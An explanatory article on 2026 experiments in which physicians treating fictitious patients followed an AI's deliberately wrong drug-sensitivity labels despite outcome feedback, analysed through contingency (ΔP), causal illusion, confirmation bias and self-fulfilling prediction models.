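# Why physicians did not learn from patient recovery data that contradicted an AI: the July 2026 experiments

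## Background: AI labels, treatment effects and learning from outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked whether physicians who could see how each patient fared would notice that an AI had sorted the patients wrongly. In two online experiments, physicians treated fictitious patients whom the AI had labeled as more or less sensitive to a drug, although the drug had the same effect on both groups. On average, the physicians gave the drug more often to patients labeled as more sensitive, judged it more effective for them, and rated it as effective even when it had no effect on anyone.

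### Software that labels patients

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, label or recommendation about a patient. One example is ArteraAI, a commercial test for men with prostate cancer. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software combines digital images of biopsy tissue with ordinary clinical data. It estimates the risk that the cancer will spread to distant parts of the body within ten years, and indicates to the physician whether the man would benefit from adding a short course of hormone therapy (androgen deprivation therapy, or ADT) to radiotherapy. Hormone therapy can cause hot flashes and muscle loss, and may harm the heart, so physicians want to avoid giving it to men it will not help.

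A patient classification system sorts patients into groups. Hospitals around the world use the Manchester Triage System, which puts patients into five levels of urgency, from non-urgent to immediate. *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025) cites it as a standard case. The system in the 2026 experiments sorted patients by how well a treatment should work for them, and ArteraAI's hormone therapy label does the same for real patients. Tools of this kind are both patient classification systems and clinical decision support.

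Labels of this kind change what physicians do. Wegener and colleagues studied 200 men in Australia. Each man and his physician made a decision about hormone therapy before seeing the ArteraAI report and again afterward. The decision changed in 27.5% of cases, and 52 of the 74 men who had first chosen hormone therapy dropped it. Physicians and patients did not always follow the label. Of the 30 men whom the test marked as likely to benefit, 17 did not get the therapy, and 12 of those 17 had a low overall risk that their cancer would spread. The size of the change is uncertain because the trial had no control group and the clinic network that funded it has a research partnership with the test's vendor.

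Regulators count on the clinician to catch a tool's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-risk fields such as healthcare. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a 2016 US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one condition is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so they don't have to rely primarily on it.

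AI labels can be wrong because the data behind them are flawed. Vinas and colleagues mention incorrect, outdated and incomplete data, and training data from a uniform group of people when the patients in the clinic are diverse. ArteraAI's developers, for example, built its hormone therapy label on older trials, whose patients had mostly received conventional doses of radiotherapy. Doses are often higher now, and Wegener and colleagues point out that higher doses may reduce the added benefit of hormone therapy. A label that was accurate for the men in those trials could therefore overstate the benefit for a man today. The review *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* also notes that, for AI pathology tools in general, trial patients may not be typical and ordinary laboratories may prepare and scan tissue differently.

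### How many physicians use AI

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February 2026, 72% of US physicians reported using AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The headline figure of 81% includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. Much of this use is reading and paperwork. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% of physicians used AI to help with diagnosis.

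Other surveys show the same trend. Doximity, which has its own AI products for physicians, reported in its *2026 AI Report* (2026) that the share of US physicians using AI in their practice rose from 47% in spring 2025 to 63% the following winter. By November 2026, more than half of the physicians in a newer Doximity survey said they used AI daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*).

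Usage logs avoid the problem of self-report. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, describes an analysis of how 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions with AI. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions, especially about treatment, accounted for 51.9% of queries, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty. The physicians in the 2026 experiments were even further from their own expertise, because the researchers had made up both the disease and the drug.

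### What a recovery rate leaves out

Suppose that 40 patients take a drug and 30 of them, or 75%, recover. Some of those patients would have recovered anyway, and the recovery rate alone does not show how many. To find out what the drug added, a physician has to know how similar patients fare without it. Suppose that another 40 patients do not take the drug, and 20 of them recover.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Total | Recovery rate |
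|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 30 | 10 | 40 | 75% |
| Did not take the drug | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |

Psychologists who study how people learn about causes call the difference between the two recovery rates the contingency, and write it ΔP ("delta P"):

ΔP = recovery rate with the drug − recovery rate without it = 30/40 − 20/40 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

If 30 of the 40 untreated patients had also recovered, ΔP would be zero and the drug would be useless, even though its recovery rate would still be 75%. A negative ΔP would mean that patients did worse with the drug than without it.

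Calculating ΔP requires both rows of the table. A physician who gives the drug to everybody has an empty second row and cannot calculate it. The rows can differ in size, because ΔP compares rates, not head counts. If 60 patients take the drug and 45 recover, while 20 go without it and 10 recover, ΔP is still 25 points. But the cases may leave a different impression, because the physician has now seen 45 recoveries with the drug and only 10 without it.

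A ΔP from real patients can differ from the drug's true effect. Chance can shift it considerably in small groups, and with 40 patients in each row, the 95% confidence interval around 25 points runs from roughly 5 to 45. The patients in the two rows may also differ from the start. If physicians reserve a drug for their sickest patients, the treated group can fare worse than the untreated group even though the drug helps. Randomized trials deal with this by assigning treatment by chance. Vinas and colleagues avoided the problem by programming each fictitious patient's chance of recovery to depend only on the drug. They could then use ΔP as the correct answer when they asked participants to rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

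### Testing the label itself

A drug can work even if the label that guides its use is wrong. The label "highly sensitive" means that the drug helps those patients more than it helps others. Checking this requires a second comparison, between ΔP for patients with one label and ΔP for patients with the other. In the invented figures below, "high-labeled" patients are those an AI called highly sensitive, and "low-labeled" patients are the rest.

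| | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without the drug | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-labeled patients | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Low-labeled patients | 60% | 35% | 25 points |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 25 percentage points in both groups, but a physician who looked only at treated patients would see 90% recover in one and 60% in the other, and might well conclude that the AI was right. The AI has picked out patients who are less ill, which may be worth knowing but is no reason to favor them when deciding who gets the drug.

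Medical researchers distinguish prognostic labels, which concern how a patient is likely to fare, from predictive labels, which concern how much a particular treatment will change that outcome. The distinction matters in practice; for example, the US Food and Drug Administration approved ArteraAI Prostate in July 2025 for prognostic risk, according to the review *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*.

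Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, made the second comparison for the hormone therapy label. The team, which included employees of the company behind the test, applied the finished model to 1,594 men from an older trial. That trial had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy alone or with four months of hormone therapy. Among the men the model labelled as likely to benefit, an estimated 14.4% of those on radiotherapy alone had distant metastases within 15 years, against 4.0% of those who also had hormone therapy. Among the remaining men, the figures were 7.4% and 6.9%. Hormone therapy prevented metastasis in about 10 men per 100 in the first group and fewer than 1 per 100 in the second, and a difference that large between the groups would seldom arise by chance (p = 0.01).

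No one could have learned this only from the men who had hormone therapy. Their rates of metastasis were close, at 4.0% and 6.9% in the two groups, and most of the difference in benefit came from how badly the first group did without treatment. Showing that took a randomized trial with a median follow-up of almost 15 years, and no physician could piece together that much evidence from a list of patients. The participants in the 2026 experiments had a much easier task because they learned each patient's outcome immediately.

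### Updating, and two kinds of feedback

Updating means changing a belief in proportion to new evidence. A physician starts with a prior belief, for instance that the AI's label is probably right, and then sees patients' outcomes. The revised belief should reflect both the prior belief and the outcomes.

Suppose a physician starts out 80% sure that a label is right, which is odds of 4 to 1. A series of patients then produces results that would be three times as likely if the label were wrong. The odds should fall to 4 to 3, or about 57%, so a physician who has updated fully still thinks the label is more likely right than wrong. A second series of equally strong results should lower the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%, and the physician should then think the label is probably wrong. A physician who still trusts a label has therefore not necessarily ignored the evidence, because the right level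 of trust depends on both the initial trust and the strength of the evidence against the label.

How easily people update their beliefs also depends on the kind of feedback they get. With answer feedback, a person learns whether an answer or piece of advice was correct. If an AI marks a spot on a scan as cancer and a biopsy finds none, the radiologist knows that the AI was wrong about that patient. Outcome feedback shows only what happened to the patient, which also depends on treatment and chance. When a low-labeled patient takes the drug and recovers, the label may be wrong, or the patient might have recovered anyway.

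No test can confirm a label about treatment benefit the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. A patient either takes the drug or does not, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient otherwise. The label can be right or wrong only about outcomes across many patients, treated and untreated. Vinas and colleagues gave physicians outcome feedback after every patient but never gave them answer feedback, so the physicians had to infer from individual recoveries and failures that the AI had sorted the patients wrongly.

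## The two experiments and their results

### The task

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, in an online task. Vinas and colleagues asked the physicians to imagine treating a rare disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development that had not yet proved effective. They told the physicians that an AI had classified each patient as highly or "lowly" sensitive to the drug, but did not say how the AI worked or whether anyone had tested it.

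For each patient, the physician saw only the name of the disease and the AI's label, with no medical history or symptoms. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had healed. Each label applied to thirty patients, who appeared in random order.

After the last patient, the physician rated how effective the drug was for each group, on a scale from 0 (completely ineffective) through 50 (moderately effective) to 100 (completely effective). Both questions appeared on the same screen, in random order.

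The other main measure was the treatment rate, the share of the 30 patients in a group to whom a physician gave the drug. The effectiveness judgments are a closer measure of what the physicians believed, because a physician who suspected the labels were wrong might still have favored high-labeled patients as a precaution.

In Experiment 1 the drug worked. 
Patients recovered 70% of the time with it and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the contingency was 50 percentage points and the correct judgment was 50 for both groups. In Experiment 2 the drug had no effect. The recovery rate was 70% with or without it, so the correct judgment was 0 for both groups.

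Vinas and colleagues predicted that physicians in both experiments would treat fewer low-labeled patients and would rate the drug as less effective for them. Internet volunteers had done both in Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), whose task the researchers adapted.

### The physicians

Vinas and colleagues recruited the physicians through Prolific, an online platform where people sign up for paid studies. They admitted only fluent English speakers who worked as doctors and had not taken part in the group's earlier experiments. Because they had not used Prolific's profession filter before, they also asked participants whether they worked in healthcare and whether they were doctors. All of them answered yes to both.

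The researchers aimed for 120 physicians in each experiment, a number they chose for economic reasons. Before collecting data for Experiment 1, they calculated that a sample of that size would give them an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. They preregistered both experiments, meaning they filed their plans in advance. The plan for Experiment 1 was to drop anyone who failed an attention check. Six physicians failed a check at the end of the instructions and nine failed another in a questionnaire about AI, which left 105. Experiment 2 had no questionnaire. Because of a technical error, 121 physicians took part instead of 120, and three failed the check in the instructions, which left 118.

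The physicians in Experiment 1 had worked for 13.1 years on average and those in Experiment 2 for 10.6 years, though experience varied widely in both samples. General medicine was the most common specialty, with 28 of the 105 physicians in Experiment 1 and 34 of the 118 in Experiment 2. The second most common was pediatrics in Experiment 1 and internal medicine in Experiment 2, each with only about a tenth of its sample.

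Vinas and colleagues give the same gender split, 58 women and 47 men, for both experiments, apparently by mistake. Those numbers add up to 105, so they cannot be right for Experiment 2. The error does not affect the results, which do not involve gender.

### Treatment rates and effectiveness judgments

The table shows the averages, with standard deviations in parentheses to indicate how much individual physicians differed.

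| | High-labeled patients | Low-labeled patients | Correct answer | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: treatment rate | 89.3% (15.6) | 55.7% (29.8) | – | 0.91 |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness judgment | 69.5 (14.7) | 51.0 (24.3) | 50 for both | 0.70 |
| Experiment 2: treatment rate | 78.3% (21.8) | 36.8% (30.9) | – | 0.95 |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness judgment | 67.6 (16.6) | 47.2 (24.7) | 0 for both | 0.69 |

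The effect size d is the average gap between the two groups of patients, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across physicians. Psychologists conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. All four gaps are statistically significant (p < 0.001 for each). The 34-point gap between the treatment rates in Experiment 1 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26 to 41 points. Vinas and colleagues preregistered an analysis of variance for Experiment 1 but reported a simpler t-test, which gives the same answer when there are only two conditions to compare.

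In Experiment 1, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 high-labeled patients and 17 of the 30 low-labeled ones. Since the drug raised every patient's chance of recovery from 20% to 70%, treating ten fewer patients meant about five fewer recoveries. Vinas and colleagues point out that a wrong label could lead to discrimination, because one group of patients would miss out on a treatment that works for them.

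In Experiment 1, the physicians' average rating of the drug was 51 for low-labeled patients, which was almost exactly right, and nearly 20 points too high for high-labeled patients. Individual ratings for the low-labeled group varied a great deal, and 50 was the middle of the scale, where people who are unsure often put their answer. The accurate average therefore does not show that the physicians judged this group well.

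The correct answer of 50 also depends on what "effective" means. Vinas and colleagues took it to mean how much the drug raises the recovery rate, but a physician might have taken it to mean how many treated patients recover, which would make the answer 70. On either reading, the correct rating was the same for both groups, but physicians on average rated the drug 18.5 points higher for high-labeled patients.

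Vinas and colleagues call the drug in Experiment 2 a pseudomedicine, meaning only that people present it as potentially useful without evidence that it works. They chose a 70% recovery rate because earlier research had found that people are especially prone to causal illusions (beliefs that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated) when most patients get better anyway.

The average physician gave this useless drug to between 23 and 24 of the 30 high-labeled patients and to 11 of the 30 low-labeled ones. These choices did not affect any patient's chance of recovery, but in a real clinic a useless drug would waste time and money, and patients might take it instead of a treatment that works.

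The physicians rated the drug close to "moderately effective" for low-labeled patients and well above that for high-labeled ones. Vinas and colleagues report that both ratings were significantly higher than zero. That test is easy to pass, because ratings could not go below zero and the average could be zero only if every physician had answered zero. The size of the error is more informative, since the physicians overrated the drug by 47 points even for patients the AI had called less sensitive.

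### Comparing the two experiments

Vinas and colleagues analyzed each experiment separately, but comparing the two shows that the physicians paid some attention to the outcomes. With both labels combined, they treated 73% of patients in Experiment 1 and 58% in Experiment 2, a difference much too large to be chance. Treated patients recovered equally often in both experiments, so the most likely reason is the recovery rate of untreated patients. Only one in five untreated patients recovered in Experiment 1, and physicians who noticed this would have had good reason to give the drug more often.

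Physicians rated the drug about equally effective in both experiments, even though its real effect fell from 50 points to zero. The average rating fell by about 2 points for high-labeled patients and 4 points for low-labeled ones, differences small enough that they could easily be due to chance. Physicians who rated the drug by how many treated patients got better would have seen the same 70% in both experiments and had no reason to change their rating.

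Vinas and colleagues recruited the two samples separately and did not assign physicians to the experiments at random, which weakens the comparison. But the samples were similar in age, experience and specialty, and the physicians did nearly the same task. It seems that outcomes influenced how often physicians gave the drug but had little influence on how well they thought it worked.

### Attitudes toward AI

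After rating the drug, the physicians in Experiment 1 rated the reliability of the AI's classification of the patients on a scale from 1 (very unreliable) to 5 (very reliable). Their average rating was 3.65, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". This is the most direct sign that the physicians, on the whole, had not noticed the error, since they had already seen 60 patients whose outcomes were unrelated to the AI's labels.

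The physicians also filled in the General Attitudes toward AI Scale, a standard questionnaire in which people rate 12 positive and eight negative statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They averaged 3.7 on the positive statements and 2.9 on the negative ones, so they were fairly positive about AI. Those with more positive attitudes tended to rate the AI in the experiment as more reliable (r = 0.37).

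Neither the AI's perceived reliability nor physicians' general attitudes toward AI predicted how often they gave the drug, or how much more often they gave it to high-labeled patients. Vinas and colleagues had expected the labels to have a stronger effect on physicians who liked AI or thought this one reliable.

The evidence for this null result is uneven. Perceived reliability showed no sign of affecting the gap between the two treatment rates (p = 0.84), although the published statistics imply that this analysis covered only 99 of the 105 physicians, and the researchers do not explain why. The result for positive attitudes was closer to significance (p = 0.07), and a study with 105 participants would miss a real effect of the size observed about half the time. The original prediction, moreover, was about the gap in effectiveness judgments. Vinas and colleagues state that attitudes and perceived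 reliability did not influence those judgments either, but they published tests only for treatment rates.

Vinas and colleagues' explanation is that people may not be aware of all their attitudes. A physician may express doubts about AI in a questionnaire but trust it automatically when making a quick decision. They did not measure these implicit attitudes but suggest that future studies should.

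A simpler explanation is that the physicians answered the reliability question after treating all 60 patients. Someone who trusted the labels at first and grew suspicious might have followed them for much of the task, then called the AI unreliable at the end. Asking at the start would have better tested whether trust in the AI leads physicians to follow it. The researchers dropped the reliability question and the questionnaire from Experiment 2, so there is no record of how reliable the physicians thought the AI was when the drug did nothing.

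### Misreadings of the study

The AI labeled patients but did not recommend whether to treat them. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) wrongly describes it as recommending more doses for the highly sensitive patients. The mistake is understandable, because Vinas and colleagues sometimes call the classification a recommendation. They also write that physicians gave "more doses" to one group, but each patient received at most one dose, so the phrase means that physicians treated more patients in that group.

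The AI labeled patients but did not instruct physicians whom to treat, and this affects how to read the results. A physician who completely believed the labels could still have given the drug to every low-labeled patient, since a drug that helps only a little may be better than nothing. Vinas and colleagues mention no side effects, costs or shortages that would have been reasons to withhold it. Physicians who withheld the drug from a low-labeled patient were therefore acting on their own conclusion from the label rather than obeying the AI.

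DHInsights also reported that physicians in Experiment 2 failed to see that the drug was useless despite evidence that their patients had not healed, but 70% of the patients did heal. To recognize that the drug didn't work, physicians had to notice that untreated patients healed just as often as treated ones, which is much harder than noticing that treated patients stay ill. The article blames "professional laziness", but the experiments did not measure how hard the physicians tried.

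OECD's *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) is an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, with an AI-written summary. The study injured nobody, because its patients were fictitious, but the entry lists it as an incident that involved physical injury. The AI was also fictitious, and the wrong labels were deliberate. The summary also places the study in Spain. The researchers work at Spanish universities, but they recruited English-speaking physicians online and do not report where those physicians live. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, cautions that the monitor does not represent its official views.

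### What the averages leave open

Хусаинов (2026), in *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении*, accurately reported the main figures to Russian readers. However, the headline begins "Doctors continued to trust", and the published results do not show how the physicians' trust changed during the task.

Vinas and colleagues report each treatment rate as an average over all the patients in a group, so the rates do not show whether a physician's decisions changed during the experiment. Suppose the first 20 patients included ten with each label, and a physician gave the drug only to the high-labeled ones, then gave it to every later patient. The physician would have treated all 30 high-labeled patients and 20 of the 30 low-labeled ones, a gap of 33 percentage points. That is almost exactly the average gap in Experiment 1, even though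 this physician stopped relying on the label a third of the way through. Another physician who favored high-labeled patients throughout could produce the same gap.

Most physicians probably had not fully seen through the labels by the end, because their ratings of the drug's effectiveness, given after the last patient, still differed between the groups. But each physician rated the drug only once, so the ratings can't show whether the difference was shrinking. Another 60 patients might have removed it or left it unchanged.

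Vinas and colleagues have posted their data and materials publicly on the Open Science Framework, an online repository for research. If the files list each physician's decisions in order, other researchers could compare decisions about the first and last patients to see whether physicians came to rely less on the labels.

The averages also do not show how many physicians followed the label. Vinas and colleagues write that most physicians gave the drug more often to high-labeled patients, but they do not give a number. The averages and standard deviations from Experiment 1 would fit a sample in which about four out of five physicians favored high-labeled patients, many of them only moderately. They would also fit a sample in which 45% of physicians treated nearly all the high-labeled patients and about a quarter of the low-labeled ones, while the other 55% ignored the label. In that second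 case, most physicians would have made their treatment decisions as the researchers hoped.

### Limits of the sample and the task

Nobody verified that the participants were physicians. Vinas and colleagues collected no identifying information, so they could not look anyone up in a medical register. They reply that people are unlikely to misremember or deceive themselves about objective facts such as their profession, specialty and years of experience. They also say that they asked participants about their profession in addition to using Prolific's filter.

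That reply deals with honest mistakes, but a paid study for doctors may also attract people who pretend to be doctors. All 241 recruits told the researchers they were doctors, but this is weak evidence, because anyone who had lied to Prolific would presumably have lied again. If some were not doctors, the results would be weaker evidence about physicians and more about people in general, and their similarity to the results from the earlier internet volunteers would be unsurprising.

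The physicians also knew far less about each patient than they would in a clinic, where they could consult the patient's history, other illnesses and the course of the disease. Vinas and colleagues left this information out deliberately, to make sure that any influence on the physicians came from the labels and not from differences in what they already knew. They acknowledge that the task may be too artificial and simple to generalize from, and advise caution in applying the results to real decisions until there are more realistic studies.

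More information about each patient might not have helped. A detailed history might have led a physician to doubt a particular label, but it might also have offered a ready explanation for any outcome that did not fit, for instance that a high-labeled patient failed to recover because of another illness.

The physicians could only give the drug or withhold it. In practice, physicians can often order another test, start with a low dose or wait and see. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and say that more realistic research should change it. With only two options, physicians who half believed a label could express this only by treating some low-labeled patients and not others.

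No patient could come to harm in the experiments, and physicians faced no consequences for clicking through without much thought. Vinas and colleagues do not discuss this separately from their general caution about artificial materials. Their attention checks offer limited help because they came in the instructions, before the first patient, and in the questionnaire, after the last. Random clicking cannot explain the results, since it would have produced similar treatment rates for both groups. But following the label is an easy shortcut for someone who does not want to keep track of 60 outcomes, and physicians might take it less often with real patients.

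Vinas and colleagues note that most physicians learn to work within established guidelines and to challenge them only for a strong reason. They suggest that physicians with more research training might be quicker to treat the label as a hypothesis and test it against the outcomes. They asked every participant about specialty and years of experience but do not report whether either made a difference.

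Finally, the physicians knew nothing about the AI's track record. Vinas and colleagues think most of the physicians probably assumed someone had validated it, and would have paid more attention to the outcomes if the instructions had called it experimental. The researchers did not test this, because all the physicians received the same description of the AI.

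## How following the label shaped the evidence physicians saw

The physicians decided whom to treat, so their choices determined what they could learn about the drug. Vinas and colleagues think several processes misled the internet volunteers in their earlier study, and the same explanation could apply to physicians. In their account, people accept the label without question and then use the drug mainly where they expect it to work, which is a form of confirmation bias. When people treat often and patients recover often, the people giving the drug develop a causal illusion and overestimate how well it works.

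### Causal illusion

In *Illusions of causality*, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) review 20 years of their group's experiments. In many of these, participants did a task much like the physicians'. The drug did nothing, yet participants often rated its effectiveness well above zero. The paper compares a causal illusion, such as the belief that a useless drug works, to an optical illusion, which can fool anyone under the right conditions.

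People tend to give the most weight to patients who took the drug and got better. The illusion therefore grows stronger when treatment or recovery is common, because there are more of these patients. In Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2013), the supposed cause was present in either 80% or 20% of cases, and the outcome occurred in either 80% or 20%, whether or not the cause was present. Participants overestimated the connection most when both were frequent.

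Experimenters have also changed how often people treat, which gives better evidence that treatment frequency matters. In one experiment that Matute and colleagues describe, some participants had a large supply of a useless drug, some had a small supply, and others only watched. Participants believed in the drug more when they saw it used often, and the frequency of use affected their belief more than whether they were treating or watching. In another experiment, participants for whom the drug caused side effects gave it less often and had a weaker illusion that it worked. Matute and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which believing in a treatment leads people to use it more, which strengthens their belief.

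The illusion should weaken slowly with more experience. Matute and colleagues simulated a standard model of learning and found that the false association faded after many cases, most slowly when cause and outcome were both frequent. People have shown the illusion after 50 cases and after 100, so it could have survived the physicians' 60 cases.

In Experiment 2, where the drug was useless, the high-labeled patients met both conditions for a strong illusion. The average physician treated 78% of them, and 70% recovered. About 16 of the 30 high-labeled patients took the drug and recovered, compared with about 8 of the 30 low-labeled patients. The illusion should therefore have been stronger for the high-labeled group, and it was. The drug in Experiment 1 did work, so the physicians' belief in it was not a causal illusion, but they wrongly thought it worked better for one group than for the other.

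### Confirmation bias

In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) uses the term to mean seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor an existing belief, usually without realizing it. Confirmation bias is a way of handling evidence, whereas a causal illusion is a mistaken conclusion, and either can occur without the other. Someone with no opinion of an ineffective drug can come to believe it works after seeing many treated patients recover, and someone who correctly believes a drug works can still look only for evidence that it does.

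In a classic example, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. People who guessed "successive even numbers" typically tested the guess with more even numbers. If the real rule is only that the numbers increase, every such test fits the rule, and the person never discovers that the guess was too narrow.

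A physician who gives the drug only to high-labeled patients has the same problem. Most of these patients recover, as the physician would expect if the label were right, but just as many would recover if it were wrong. Nickerson points out that an observation is informative only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. To test the label, the physician also has to give the drug to low-labeled patients and see whether it helps them less.

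A physician who believes the label and wants to heal people would also favor high-labeled patients, so this preference is not necessarily confirmation bias. Yarritu and Matute (2015) acknowledge in *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior* that they could not separate these motives in their participants. The experiment in *Biased Sampling and Causal Estimation of Health-Related Information* comes closer to separating them because its participants could not heal anyone through their choices. They looked up patients' records to investigate whether a drug caused an allergic reaction. Those who searched by treatment still preferred the records of patients who had taken the drug, and people who looked at too few untreated patients could overestimate the connection between the drug and the reaction.

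### How a wrong label came to predict recovery

In Experiment 1, the physicians' own choices made the label look right. The table shows how many recoveries to expect from the average physician's choices, given that 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

| Experiment 1 | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug | All recoveries | Overall recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
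| High-labeled patients | 18.9 of 27 | 0.6 of 3 | 19.5 of 30 | 65% |
| Low-labeled patients | 11.9 of 17 | 2.6 of 13 | 14.5 of 30 | 48% |

The high-labeled patients did better only because more of them took the drug. But a physician who remembered roughly how many patients in each group got well, and forgot who had been treated, would have thought that the AI was right. The difference follows from a simple formula:

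overall recovery rate = recovery rate without the drug + (ΔP × treatment rate)

With a ΔP of 50 percentage points, each additional 10 points in the treatment rate adds 5 points to the overall recovery rate. The physicians' treatment rates differed by about 34 points, so the recovery rates differed by about 17. A physician who followed the label completely, treating every high-labeled patient and no low-labeled ones, would have seen 70% of the high-labeled patients and 20% of the low-labeled patients recover, while one who treated everyone would have seen 70% recover in both groups.

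Physicians could have avoided this mistake by comparing the treated patients in the two groups. About 19 of 27 recovered in one group and 12 of 17 in the other, or roughly 70% in each. They had seen all of these outcomes, but one at a time and in random order.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that the same thing can happen with real prediction models. In its example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumor grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumors because they are likely to die soon. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit. Those patients now die even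 sooner, and the model appears to predict survival very well.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues measure a model's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting as half. They prove that if a treatment helps everyone, and doctors go from treating everyone to treating only patients with a good predicted outcome, the model's AUC will stay the same or rise, even though the patients who lose the treatment will be worse off.

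The drug in Experiment 1 helped everyone, so the proof applies. The AI's labels contained no information about any patient, so if the physicians had treated all 60 patients, the labels would have had an AUC of 0.5 as a predictor of recovery. The average physician's treatment choices would raise the AUC to about 0.59, and following the labels completely would raise it to 0.75.

An increase in accuracy does not prove that a label did harm, either, because whether the label helped depends on whom the physicians would have treated without it. If the alternative had been to give nobody the drug, following the label would have healed more patients and raised the AUC by just as much.

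### Why this cannot explain Experiment 2

In Experiment 2, patients recovered 70% of the time with or without the drug. Treating one group more often therefore did not change its overall recovery rate, and physicians would have seen about 70% of patients recover in each group. Yet they rated the drug 20 points higher for high-labeled patients, slightly more than the 18-point gap in Experiment 1. The difference in overall recovery between the groups may have misled some physicians in Experiment 1, but it cannot have been the only cause of the gap in ratings.

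Nickerson distinguishes self-fulfilling prophecies from biased interpretations. A self-fulfilling prophecy changes what happens, so a neutral observer can see the change too. In Experiment 1, anyone counting recoveries would have found more of them among high-labeled patients. A biased interpretation changes only how people read events. In a 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross, two groups watched the same video of a child taking a test. The group that believed the child came from a wealthy background rated her abilities above her grade level, and the group that believed she came from a poor one rated them below it.

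Biased interpretation could explain the results of Experiment 2, but so could the uneven number of treated patients. Physicians saw about twice as many high-labeled patients recover after taking the drug. People who judge a treatment by its number of successes would rate it higher for that group even if they didn't believe the label.

### What the physicians' ratings were based on

The ratings may have been similar in the two experiments because physicians reported the recovery rate of treated patients, which was 70% in both, without accounting for patients who would have recovered anyway. The table compares their ratings with those that this rule and some others would produce.

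| | Exp. 1, high-labeled | Exp. 1, low-labeled | Exp. 2, high-labeled | Exp. 2, low-labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| ΔP | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery rate of treated patients | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Recovery rate of all patients | 65 | 48 | 70 | 70 |
| Share of all patients who took the drug and recovered | 63 | 39 | 55 | 26 |

Physicians' ratings of the drug for high-labeled patients almost exactly matched the recovery rate of treated patients, but their ratings for low-labeled patients were about 20 points below it in both experiments. Treated low-labeled patients recovered just as often as treated high-labeled ones, so physicians who consistently rated the drug by how often treated patients recovered would have rated it at about 70 for both groups.

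The recovery rate of all patients is within 5 points of both ratings in Experiment 1, but it does not match the rating for low-labeled patients in Experiment 2. The share of patients who both took the drug and recovered ranks the four groups in the same order as the ratings, as we would expect if physicians counted successes. But this share is lower than the ratings, especially for low-labeled patients in Experiment 2. The matching order is weak evidence that physicians counted successes, because the treatment rates follow the same order, and physicians who believed the labels would also have rated the drug higher for the patients they treated more.

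Physicians may also have combined the outcomes with the label. A physician who noticed that about 70% of treated patients recovered could have answered 70% for the high-labeled group, then given a lower number for the other group because the AI had called those patients less sensitive. This would produce ratings close to the actual ones, but so would a mixture of physicians using different rules, and averages cannot show which happened.

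The rating scale probably raised the scores, because the correct answer in Experiment 2 was at the bottom of the scale and people tend to avoid the ends. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023) tested the size of this effect in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*. Participants watched a light turn on and off and judged whether it caused electric shocks, which were equally likely with the light on or off. One group used a scale from 0 to 100, and another used a scale from −100 to 100, which put the correct answer, zero, in the middle.

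In their first experiment, the light was on in 75% of cases and a shock occurred in 75%. The average rating was 57 on the one-sided scale and 39 on the two-sided one. In their second experiment, both figures were 50%, and the average ratings were 43 and 17, respectively. The illusion was real, since it appeared on both scales, but the one-sided scale exaggerated it. The physicians' average of 47 for low-labeled patients in Experiment 2 may therefore greatly overstate how strongly they believed in the drug. The scale is a poor explanation for the gap between the two groups of patients, though, because physicians used the same scale for both.

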